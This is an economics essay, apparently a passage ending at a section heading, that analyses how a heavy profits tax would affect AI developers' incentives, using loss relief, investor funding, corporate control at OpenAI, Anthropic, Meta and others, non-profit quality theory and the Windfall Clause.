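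A company without profits gets no payment from the tax authority for its losses. Since 2018, most American companies have also been unable to deduct a new loss from the profits of earlier years, apart from a temporary exception during the pandemic. They can carry losses forward indefinitely, but the losses earn no interest and can cancel at most 80% of a later year's taxable income. A developer with $50 billion of past losses that then makes a taxable profit of $10 billion can deduct only $8 billion. It owes $420 million in tax, even though its past losses exceed that profit by $40 billion.

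Selling the company doesn't preserve much of the losses' tax value either. After a change of ownership, the law caps the old losses the buyer can deduct each year at the company's sale value multiplied by an official interest rate. If a failed developer sells for $1 billion and the rate is 3.5%, the buyer can deduct at most $35 million a year, however many billions the developer lost.

The combined effect is large. Suppose the developer in the example spends 10 now and would make its first profit in five years, and investors discount the future at 8% a year. Under a 40% Brown tax, the government would pay it 4 immediately. Under a 40% tax with the American carry-forward, it would have a one-in-five chance of succeeding and saving that 4 in five years, so the relief is worth about 0.5 today.

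Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, puts the company's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, its costs at $34 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. Taxable losses differ from operating losses, but if they were the same here, a government that refunded the full tax value of losses would have owed OpenAI about $4.4 billion at a 21% rate, or $8.4 billion at 40%. It is hard to imagine Congress passing a tax on AI profits that began with a payment of that size to OpenAI.

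OpenAI may get a little relief indirectly, because it rents much of its computing power. Nearly half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. A company with large profits can deduct the price of its servers straight away and pay tax later on the rent they bring in, and competition may force it to pass some of that benefit on to its customers. But OpenAI still can't deduct the rent it pays until it has profits of its own.

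Anthropic, by contrast, is close to breaking even. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion. A company in this position can often deduct one period's loss from the next period's profit, so it gets nearly full relief as long as business goes well. Anthropic has also used little of its investors' money. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

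But Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. If demand for its models collapsed, it could run up enormous losses with no profits to set them against, so it would get no tax relief when its investors needed it most.

### Corporate structure and motive

Large groups can offset the losses of one business against the profits of another, which gives them an advantage over stand-alone developers regardless of motive. The table shows each developer's expected gain, including b, before and after a 40% tax, using the running example of C = 10 and p = 0.2. The developers in profitable groups get full relief at once, while the stand-alone developers can deduct their costs only if they succeed.

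| Developer | R = 60, no tax | R = 60, 40% tax | R = 40, no tax | R = 40, 40% tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit-seeker in a profitable group | 2.0 | 1.2 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| b = 1.5, in a profitable group | 3.5 | 2.7 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Profit-seeker, stand-alone | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| b = 1.5, stand-alone | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.9 |

When R is 60, the tax drives out both stand-alone developers, including the committed one, while both developers in profitable groups stay. In this example, an advertising business protects a developer better than a mission does. The tax brings in only the committed developer inside a profitable group, when R is 40. The subsidy for ideology therefore goes mainly to people who already control large taxable profits, such as a founder with secure control of a profitable company.

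The real companies fit this picture only loosely. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic has no search engine or cloud business to absorb its losses. Google has both and is a more conventional commercial company. Musk's xAI, whatever its motives, can set its losses against any taxable profit from SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

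The advantage of belonging to a group is also limited, because a company can use losses only to reduce tax it would otherwise owe. The largest technology groups already pay far less than the headline rate, so another loss can save them less.

Stand-alone developers could respond by selling themselves to a profitable company. The buyer could deduct little of the developer's losses from before the sale, but all of its losses afterwards. It would generally need to own at least 80% of the developer to combine their tax returns, so a minority stake like Microsoft's in OpenAI is not enough. A heavy profits tax with poor loss relief might therefore leave fewer independent developers and give more of the decisions to whoever runs the largest technology groups.

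A temporary tax could favour those groups even more. Hebous and his co-authors describe how a company that already earns excess profits can deduct new investment while the rate is high and collect the revenue after the rate falls. Suppose Congress added a 40% surtax to the 21% corporate tax for a few years and let companies deduct their spending at once. Google could then spend 10 on the example project and save 6.1 in tax, for a net cost of 3.9. If the revenue arrived after the surtax expired, Google would expect to keep 0.2 × 60 × 0.79 = 9.5. Its expected profit would be about 5.6, compared with 2 with no taxes. A newcomer without profits would save nothing from the surtax. Windfall taxes are often temporary, so an AI tax of this kind could make the richest developers race harder for purely commercial reasons.

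A legislature could close much of the gap by refunding the tax value of losses, or by letting companies sell their losses to others that could deduct them. Barring companies from deducting AI losses from other profits would also close it, but only by taking relief away from Google.

### Excess profit and the reward for a risky success

Even a government willing to share losses has to decide which profits are excessive. In the running example, the winner makes a profit of 50 on an outlay of 10. Only 10 of that profit is a true rent, although all of it looks like a windfall. Developers needed the prospect of the other 40 to try at all, because four out of five lose their whole outlay, and a winner therefore needs revenue of 50, or a profit of 40, for them to break even on average.

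An excess-profits tax on the wartime model, with an allowance of 8% of capital, would exempt only 0.8 of the winner's profit and tax the other 49.2. At a 40% rate, the expected tax is 3.9, almost the same as under an ordinary profits tax without loss relief, so the profit-seeker leaves. In reality the allowance could be even smaller, because a developer that deducts its research costs immediately may have little capital on its books, even though most of its investment is in research. A tax on excess profits can therefore still drive out profit-seeking developers, as critics fear, if it doesn't give refunds to the losers.

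The law could make up for the missing refunds by giving winners a bigger deduction. In this example, a deduction of 50, five times the actual cost, would be enough. The winner would pay 40% of 10, the expected tax would be 0.8, and the profit-seeker would stay. But a deduction of five times the cost is right only for a one-in-five chance, and nobody knows the odds of success in AI. Developers would also have an incentive to understate their odds to the tax authorities to get a larger deduction.

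Higher rates for bigger profits make the problem worse. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes them for the most profitable companies, suggesting that OpenAI might pay more than 30% on $100 billion of net income while a small business paid 20%. It defends the idea as consistent with taxing rents. Very large profits often contain large rents, but a successful long shot also produces very large profits. Suppose the government taxed the winner's profit of 50 at 30% and refunded losses at 20%. The expected tax would be 3 on the win minus a refund of 1.6 on losses, or 1.4, which is 70% of the expected profit of 2. A company certain to earn a profit of 2 would pay only 20%.

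Korinek and Lockwood suggest that a practical system might include windfall taxes that start once returns pass a set threshold. A high threshold would protect many risky ventures, but no single threshold would protect all of them. For example, a 40% tax on profits above 40, with no refunds for losses, would affect three projects differently even if each cost 10 and had an expected profit of 2. A developer with an 80% chance of 15 in revenue would never pay the tax. One with a 20% chance of 60 would expect to pay 0.8 and would stay. One with a 5% chance of 240 would expect to pay 3.8, more than its expected profit, and would leave if it were only in the business for the money.

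## The case that no developer can race without investors' money

The examples so far have treated a developer as one decision-maker who both funds the work and enjoys b, the non-monetary value of taking part. In most AI companies, the founders have the mission and outside investors provide nearly all of the money. If a tax makes the investors withdraw, it hardly matters how much the founders want to carry on, because they cannot buy enough computing power without that money. On this view, a profits tax would slow an ideologically driven developer as much as any other, and might slow it more, because a company founded for a cause seldom has an older business to fund it.

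### A founder with a cause and no cash

Suppose again that a developer must spend C = 10 for a one-in-five chance of earning R = 60. Its founders value taking part at b = 3 but have no money. Without a tax, the project brings in 12 on average. Investors who only need to break even will put up the whole 10 for five-sixths of the company, and the founders keep the remaining sixth.

Under a 40% tax with no loss relief, a winner owes 20 and keeps 40, so the project brings in only 8 on average. Investors will not pay more than 8, even for every share in the company. The founders would contribute the remaining 2 the project needs, because they value pursuing it at 3, but they don't have the money. When they could fund the project themselves, they stayed in the race at any tax rate up to 50%. Now they drop out above 20%, as the profit-seekers do.

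More generally, write V for what the project brings in on average after tax, and W for the money that the founders and any like-minded backers can put in. The project goes ahead if

min(b, W) ≥ C − V

The right-hand side is the shortfall that profit-minded investors will not cover. In the example, it equals 10t − 2, which is zero at a tax rate of 20%, 2 at 40% and 6 at 80%. The left-hand side is the smaller of what the founders are willing to pay and what they can afford. A fanatic with b = 100 and savings of 1 drops out once the rate passes 30%, while a milder enthusiast with b = 3 and savings of 10 stays in until 50%. High rates therefore favour founders who are both strongly committed to a cause and wealthy.

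A tax with full loss relief would leave no shortfall in this example. As the last section showed, it would help founders who want to run a project at a loss, but they would still have to pay their own share of the loss in cash.

### How OpenAI outgrew its donors

OpenAI's history is the best evidence for this argument. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose stated goal was to advance AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI (2024) reports that it received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Elon Musk. Cloud companies also gave it free or discounted computing worth at least $100 million.

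The laboratory then found that the most capable systems needed far more computing than donors would pay for. By 2019 it estimated it would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The cash donations came to less than 1.5% of that.

Its solution was a new kind of company, which OpenAI (2019) called "capped-profit". The non-profit controlled the company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. All investors had to sign an agreement that the company's charter came before their financial stake. The first round raised a little over $100 million from backers OpenAI described as "mission-aligned", such as Reid Hoffman's charitable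 foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures. Microsoft then invested $1 billion.

The 2019 announcement gave a second reason for the new structure, which was to help with hiring by offering staff "startup-like equity". Researchers paid partly in shares have much the same interest in after-tax profit as investors do, although some may accept less because they believe in the work.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, told Fortune (2019) that the company licensed technology to pay for its work on AGI and would refuse any licence that conflicted with the mission. OpenAI built its first product a year later, and has since explained that it needed to show investors its technology could earn money before AGI arrived. So the need for capital was already affecting what the company did, whether or not the mission had changed.

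OpenAI's cap on investor returns resembles an excess-profits tax with a rate of zero up to a very high threshold and 100% above it. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could keep everything up to $1 billion. Despite this high limit, OpenAI wrote by the end of 2024 that investors wanted to back it but "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Fortune (2024) reported that the cap and the unusual structure might have led some potential investors to decline. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*, which cites Reuters, OpenAI had promised investors in its then-latest round that it would remove the cap within two years.

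This is probably the closest thing to a trial of how AI investors react to a levy on very large profits, and they disliked it. The trial was imperfect because investors objected to the whole structure, so nobody can tell how much of the trouble came from the cap alone. They could also take their money to a rival without a cap. A tax on every American developer would remove that option, although investors could still turn to other industries or countries.

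In October 2025, OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares that put no cap on returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at that date as 26% for the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation still appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Investors got the cap removed without gaining control of the company, which suggests that they will tolerate a mission more readily than a cap on what they can earn.

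Earlier that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company would need hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services broadly available, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI shakes up corporate structure with goal of scaling up AGI investment*. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to TMTPost's Chinese news report *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年*.

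OpenAI spends money very quickly. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10 billion in the third, with adjusted operating losses of $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion. At the third-quarter rate, all the cash donors ever gave OpenAI would cover its losses for a little over a day. In February the company began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, recalls that Altman had once called the idea "unsettling" and promised to use it only as a last resort.

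Investors have become harder to persuade. In September 2026 OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut the plan to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when interest fell short, and moved its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* reported that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion by early December and was struggling to raise the rest.

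A 50% profits tax would make this harder, though perhaps less than one might expect. At today's 21% federal rate, owners keep 79 cents of each dollar of taxable profit. At 50% they would keep 50 cents, which is 37% less. If investors expected the higher rate to last and paid proportionately less for shares, OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion would fall to about $790 billion.

OpenAI's adjusted losses are running at about $44 billion a year. If that is roughly the cash it needs from investors, it would have to sell 3.5% of the company each year at the higher valuation and 5.5% at the lower one. The extra two percentage points a year would be unwelcome to existing owners, but the company could survive it. These figures make its position look somewhat better than it is, because they assume that it eventually gets the full tax value of its losses.

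The larger danger is that investors stop expecting any profits. A company that must keep raising money is vulnerable to any bad news, and a new tax could arrive in the same month as a disappointing model. OpenAI's mission would not protect the company then, unless the OpenAI Foundation or someone else could fund it.

### Anthropic's money

Anthropic's finances look very different, but it also needed investors to get this far. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's October securities filing, Parekh (2026) reports that $110.8 billion of the $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised came from financing in the first half of 2026.

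Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. When the sale closed, it put its own receipts from the public offering at about $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It raised another $26.0 billion by selling non-voting shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Together with the $131.7 billion it held at the end of June, these sums come to about $249 billion, before fees and excluding anything the company has earned or spent since June.

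This cash would cover less than a third of the roughly $800 billion in computing commitments shown in the October filing, so customers or new investors will have to pay for the rest. The commitments include about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's AI chips and about $115 billion with Google's cloud business. The higher figure of $895.4 billion in the last section comes from a later report on Anthropic's third quarter.

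Customers have begun to cover Anthropic's computing costs. In the first quarter of 2025, the company spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue, and by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Its filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but about $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash loss, recorded because notes that convert into shares rose in value along with the company.

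A developer with a mission has a particular reason to want paying customers, because if revenue covers its costs, it no longer has to persuade investors every year that the mission will be profitable.

A profits tax would take part of any future profits Anthropic makes, but none of the money investors have already put in. Shareholders who regret investing can sell their shares, but they cannot make the company return the cash. If a tax made racing unprofitable, a profit-seeking developer with $200 billion in the bank might stop and return the money to shareholders, while an ideologically committed one could spend it all on computing. The argument that developers depend on investors is therefore strongest before a developer raises its money and weaker for some years afterwards.

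If Congress had passed a lasting 50% tax before November 2026, it would have hit Anthropic's offering. If it passes one in early 2027, the tax could hit OpenAI's planned listing while Anthropic is spending money it has already raised. Both companies profess a mission, so the timing of the tax would favour one ideologically driven developer over another.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's investors have agreed to have very little say in how the company uses their money. The S-1 it filed on 26 October 2026, which describes the company to prospective shareholders, sets out two layers of control.

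The first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It can elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of stock. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June.

The second layer is a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. It pays no dividend and has no claim on the company's assets. All other voting shares together carry 49.9%, however many the company issues.

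Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains when the founders could lose this power. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among public shareholders. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, until then the founders can overrule even the Trust if the employees side with them.

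Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. But Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range it had proposed, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Buyers may still have applied a discount, but it did not prevent the largest offering in history. They accepted the company's mission and shares with almost no voting power because they expected to make money anyway.

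Investors have not yet had to find out what happens when profit and public benefit conflict. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. A 50% tax might bring that test sooner, because shareholders would have less profit to offset whatever the company spends on its purpose. Although they could not vote the founders out, they could refuse to buy the next issue of shares.

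On the same assumptions as for OpenAI, a 50% rate would reduce Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation to about $950 billion. In November the company raised about $118 billion by selling a stake of roughly 8%. At the lower valuation, raising the same amount would have required selling about 12%. The founders' Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes, because new shares cannot dilute it. A tax can therefore make capital more expensive for a company like this without reducing its controllers' voting power.

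At this valuation, Anthropic's after-tax value could in principle fall by more than 90% before the whole company was worth less than the $118 billion it wanted to raise. But that estimate depends on enormous future profits, and Anthropic made a small operating loss in its latest quarter. Fortune (2026) noted in August that the average company in the Nasdaq 100 index traded at about 34 times its past year's earnings and 25 times its expected earnings. At those multiples, a company worth $1.5 trillion would earn $44 billion to $60 billion a year after tax. That would require pre-tax profit of $56 billion to $76 billion at a 21% tax rate, or $88 billion to $120 billion at 50%.

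The founders have said they will give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. They would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each. The pledge is stronger evidence of their motives than a slogan, but most of the giving is still to come, and each founder would still keep a large fortune.

A profits tax might still matter to them. If they keep the pledge, 80 cents of every dollar the tax takes from the value of their shares would come out of what they give away, and people may want money for a cause as badly as others want it for themselves.

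### Developers that live on other businesses

Google and Meta can pay for training runs out of advertising profits, without asking investors for permission each time. In principle, a higher tax on all of a group's profits need not reduce the amount it can spend on AI. Suppose a group earns $100 billion before its AI costs, spends $80 billion on AI and can deduct all of it at once. At a 21% rate, it owes tax on $20 billion and has $15.8 billion left. At 50%, it has $10 billion left. The AI budget is $80 billion either way, and the higher tax reduces only the money left for shareholders.

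If a separate tax on AI profits prevented the group from deducting its AI costs from its advertising income, it would first have to pay 21% on the full $100 billion. That would leave at most $79 billion for AI, which is still a large budget.

Whether a company keeps spending depends on who controls it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through special shares. The founders of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, have a mission of their own, but they spend Alphabet's money and could not use it to keep racing if Page and Brin decided to stop.

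Alphabet also funds a rival, Anthropic. Nolan (2026) valued Alphabet's stake at about $135 billion in June, and reported that Google had committed up to another $40 billion in April, $10 billion of it immediately and the rest if Anthropic met certain milestones. If a tax led Google to cut its AI investments, it could weaken this mission-driven developer as well as Google's own laboratory.

Mark Zuckerberg's super-voting shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot force him to drop a project. He said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. His record is consistent with that view. In 2022 Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds while its virtual-reality division lost $13.7 billion. Under pressure from shareholders, Zuckerberg then cut thousands of jobs across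 the company, but he kept funding the division, which lost $16.1 billion the next year.

A 50% tax would therefore probably do little to stop Zuckerberg if he wanted to continue. He may also want profit, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its AI spending he would approve on commercial grounds alone. His case shows only that a controlling founder of a profitable company can act on a large b without anyone else's approval.

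Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which owns xAI, but his company has also relied on the stock market. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after the underwriters bought extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). xAI can draw on that money and on any cash the group's rockets and satellites produce.

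A 50% tax on SpaceX would lower its share price and make another large share sale more expensive, but it would not take back the $85.7 billion already raised. Most of Musk's very large personal fortune is in shares of his companies, so a tax that reduced their value would also reduce how much of his own money he could spend.

The same is true of most of the big fortunes that might fund a mission in AI. The Anthropic founders' combined shares were worth about $139 billion at the offering price. With a 50% tax, they would be worth about $88 billion on the simple assumptions above. W in the formula therefore shrinks as the tax rate rises. A founder who sells shares to pay for computing also still relies on a buyer who wants profit.

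### Two smaller developers

Safe Superintelligence is nearly a pure example of a company with a mission and no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two others in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence and nothing else. The founders said their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressures. But by April 2025 they had raised about $3 billion from outside investors, including Alphabet and Nvidia, and the last round valued the company at $32 billion.

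That $3 billion is less than OpenAI's average monthly adjusted loss in its latest quarter. If Safe Superintelligence wants to train models as large as its rivals', it will probably have to raise much more. It is a stand-alone company with a low chance of success, the kind of project that a tax with poor loss relief hurts most. A 50% tax could therefore stop one of the industry's most mission-driven developers while leaving Google and Meta in the race.

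The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best counterexample to the claim that every developer needs outside investors. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its early models. Liang said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was restrictions on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released that December, at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, but is still tiny by American standards.

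An American profits tax would hardly affect a company like DeepSeek, because High-Flyer, which funds it, makes its money from trading in China. DeepSeek's founder could use profits from that business to pay for a competitive model without promising anyone a return. But DeepSeek was catching up, using methods that other companies had already spent heavily to develop, so its early costs are much weaker evidence of what it costs to be first.

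### Investors with other reasons to pay

The investor argument also depends on investors caring only about profit from their shares, and some don't. OpenAI's first round included a charitable foundation, and one of Anthropic's early investors was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on the dangers of AI. Backers like these may accept a lower return, and their money counts towards W in the formula. They can get a developer started, but they have not funded one at the frontier. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was already several times larger than the round that the foundation joined.

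Suppliers are a more important exception, because they can afford very large investments and may gain from them even if the shares do badly. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the money on chips that cost the chipmaker $5 billion to make. The chipmaker earns a $5 billion profit on the chips and pays about $1 billion of tax on it, so it has given up about $6 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. If a 50% tax on the developer reduced the shares' value to $6.3 billion, the chipmaker would still come out slightly ahead.

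The deal would not pay if the tax covered the chipmaker too. At a 50% rate, the chipmaker would owe $2.5 billion on its sale, so the shares would cost it $7.5 billion. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have bought the chips. During a shortage, the chipmaker could sell them to another customer for cash, so it would value the developer's shares much as any other investor would.

Suppliers bought $26.0 billion of the shares that Anthropic sold in November, a bit over a fifth of the money it received. Cloud and chip companies may therefore keep funding some developers after ordinary investors stop, especially if the law taxes developers but not the companies that equip them. But they would do so for the sake of their own sales, and would have little reason to prefer customers with a mission.

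Every developer considered here has depended on investors who hoped for profit or on the past profits of another business, so that part of the argument holds up well. But a profits tax might not affect them all equally, because some have already raised the money they need for the next few years and others belong to a profitable group that can fund them. OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, both of which have missions, look the most exposed. The developers that could best withstand a tax are often controlled by a few people whom shareholders cannot remove.

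| Developer | Main source of money | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Share sales to investors and suppliers; increasingly customers | Seven co-founders through the Class F share; the Trust elects most of the board |
| OpenAI | Repeated investment rounds; customers | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board |
| xAI | SpaceX's share sale and other businesses | Elon Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Alphabet |
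| Meta | Advertising profits | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture investors, Alphabet and Nvidia | Its founders, led by Ilya Sutskever |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer's trading profits in its early years | Liang Wenfeng |

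## The case that less profit would leave better motives

Some people who expect a profits tax to change who builds AI would welcome the change. They see money as the most dangerous reason to race, because it rewards speed while other people bear much of the harm if a system goes wrong. If the developers who wanted to get rich left, those who stayed might be more careful and easier to persuade to slow down.

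### Taking the money out of AI

The plainest statement of this view is the 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post that proposed a heavy tax on AI profits. Its author wrote it quickly, during a rush of new tools built on language models, and expected investors to follow. The author thought trillions of dollars might go into whatever AI products would sell, and doubted that capital markets would handle the risk of a catastrophe well. An investor in a careless company can lose only the money invested, but the damage could reach people who never invested.

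The author hoped that once AI stopped being profitable, developers would coordinate more easily and the remaining incentives would favour safety. A heavy tax might achieve much of what a moratorium on AI development would, but with less surveillance and force because it would apply only to companies.

The post gives no evidence for its guess that prestige motivates people less than money does, and the guess is more convincing for researchers than for founders. A researcher can build a reputation with a clever paper on a small model or with work on safety, while a founder's prestige depends much more on having the best model.

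The author also had doubts about the plan. Slowing the spread of AI products could make later advances arrive more suddenly. Companies employ many of the people who work on AI safety, so a tax that cut investment could put them out of work. The author suggests replacing their jobs with public grants, which would cost about $160 million a year for the roughly 400 safety researchers in the post's 2022 count, though this would give whoever awarded the grants a lot of power. The race would also continue in other countries. And some people think the world would be safer with one developer well ahead. If they are right, cutting off the leader's funding might be a mistake.

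### Quality that buyers cannot see

The post barely explains why a company that stayed in the race would take more care. One reason comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who argued in 1980 that people turn to non-profits when they can't check what they are buying. A family may not know whether a nursing home cares for its residents properly or just keeps them sedated, and the owner of a commercial home can keep whatever it saves by skimping. Non-profits aren't allowed to distribute profits to the people who control them, so their managers have less reason to cheat.

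*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned this into a simple model. A founder sells a product first and chooses its quality, q, afterwards, when the buyer can no longer do anything about it. Skimping saves money, but each unit of missing quality also does the founder an amount k of non-monetary harm, such as a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience. If k is 3 and the next unit of quality always costs q, so that each unit costs more than the last, a commercial founder stops at q = 3, because another unit would cost more than it is worth to the founder.

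The founder of a non-profit can enjoy a surplus only through perks, such as better offices or longer holidays. Suppose the founder values a dollar of perks at 60 cents. Saving a dollar on quality is then worth only 60 cents, so the founder keeps improving the product until q = 5, where the next unit of quality costs $5 that could have bought perks the founder values at $3. In general, q = k/d, where d is what a dollar of profit is worth to the person in charge.

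Glaeser and Shleifer do not discuss profits taxes, but a tax at rate t should have much the same effect, with d = 1 − t. If a profitable company pays 40% tax and can deduct its safety spending, its owners also keep only 60 cents of every dollar they save by skimping on safety. They would choose 5 units of safety instead of 3, so the tax would improve safety even if no developer left the race. A stand-alone developer with a one-in-five chance of success and no loss relief would still keep an average of 92 cents of every dollar saved, so it would raise safety only to about 3.3.

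Glaeser and Shleifer list three conditions for softer incentives to reduce cheating. The cheating must hurt the other party, it must make money, and it must have some non-monetary downside for the cheat. Skimping on hidden safety work in AI fits the second condition well. A customer can see whether a chatbot writes good code but can't easily tell whether the developer cut short its tests for dangerous abilities, and cutting them short gets the product to market sooner.

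The first condition fits less well, because a dangerous AI model may mostly hurt people who never bought it. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a selfish founder may choose to run a non-profit because buyers pay more when they trust the quality. Buyers are less likely to pay extra to protect strangers. Developers therefore have less reason to limit their profits voluntarily, which is an argument for government limits.

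The third condition is the most doubtful. If a founder thinks the dangers are imaginary and expects no damage to the company's reputation, k is zero and so is k/d, whatever the tax rate. A profits tax reduces the money founders give up by acting on their conscience, but it doesn't create moral concerns in founders who have none.

The model also helps explain why companies tend to abandon voluntary limits on profit when a lot of money is at stake. Suppose buyers will pay 5 more for each unit of quality they expect. In the example above, the non-profit offers two more units than the commercial company, so it can charge 10 more. Those units cost an extra 8, which leaves 2. The founder also avoids 6 worth of guilt or lost reputation, for a total gain of 8, but loses 40% of the value of the profit. The non-profit form is therefore attractive only if the profit is below 20. Glaeser and Shleifer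 conclude that a very profitable company is unlikely to be a non-profit. OpenAI's replacement of its profit cap with ordinary shares is at least consistent with that.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, argues, however, that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, because their managers want leisure as well as income and will cheat on quality to save effort as well as money. The problem may be worse in AI, because a founder who wants to be first loses prestige with every month of extra testing, and a profits tax does not reduce that loss.

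The evidence from other industries is also hard to interpret. Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that some studies comparing non-profit and commercial hospitals had trouble finding any difference in quality. They reply that quality a court can't verify may be equally hard for an economist to measure. This could well be true, but it makes the theory difficult to test.

Outside certification can also protect buyers. Diamond sellers, for example, are ordinary businesses, and customers rely on a separate institute to certify the stones. The institute is a non-profit, presumably to make it harder for sellers to corrupt. If outside testers could check AI models as reliably, developers' motives would matter less.

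### A promise to give the profits away

The best-known proposal for limiting AI profits without a tax is the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by a developer to give away part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggested rates that rise with a company's annual profit as a share of world output. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

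In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. If the company had a 1% chance of ever earning that much, and investors discounted the future at 10% a year, the promise would cost it about $650 million in today's terms, even if it then had to pay every year forever. They hoped companies would readily sign the clause because the cost was distant and unlikely.

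In a longer report the next year, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) consider the objection that investors would prefer companies that had not signed. They call this a valid concern because it could make the more public-spirited companies less likely to win. Suppose two developers each need 10 for a one-in-five chance of revenue of 60, and one has promised to give away 10% of its profit. If that company wins, it gives away 5 of its profit of 50. On average, investors would get back 12 from the company that made no promise and 11 from the one that did. To raise the 10, the first must sell about 83% of its shares and the second about 91%.

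The report tentatively suggests letting companies pay in shares instead of cash, and giving new investors a claim that ranks ahead of the charity's. This would not help much, because investors care about how much of the eventual profit they will receive, whatever form the donation takes. If the law exempted new shares from the promise altogether, a company could reduce a 50% obligation to 5% by issuing nine new shares for every old one.

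A compulsory tax solves the problem more simply. If both developers have to pay 10%, investors expect 11 from each, and neither gains by being less generous. The developer that promised to donate would still be worse off if it had to pay both the tax and the donation, so the 2020 report suggests letting a well-designed tax replace the obligation.

A tax also avoids the problem of persuading companies to sign a windfall clause, because a tax authority can make them all pay, at least within its own borders. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that managers have a duty to their shareholders, so the companies closest to a windfall should be the least willing to sign. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add that companies need to believe the other signatories will keep their promises.

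On the other hand, founders who voluntarily promise to give up money for the public good reveal something about themselves. If a tax required every founder to give up money, investors, employees and officials would learn less about which ones would do it by choice.

### How developers with a mission have behaved

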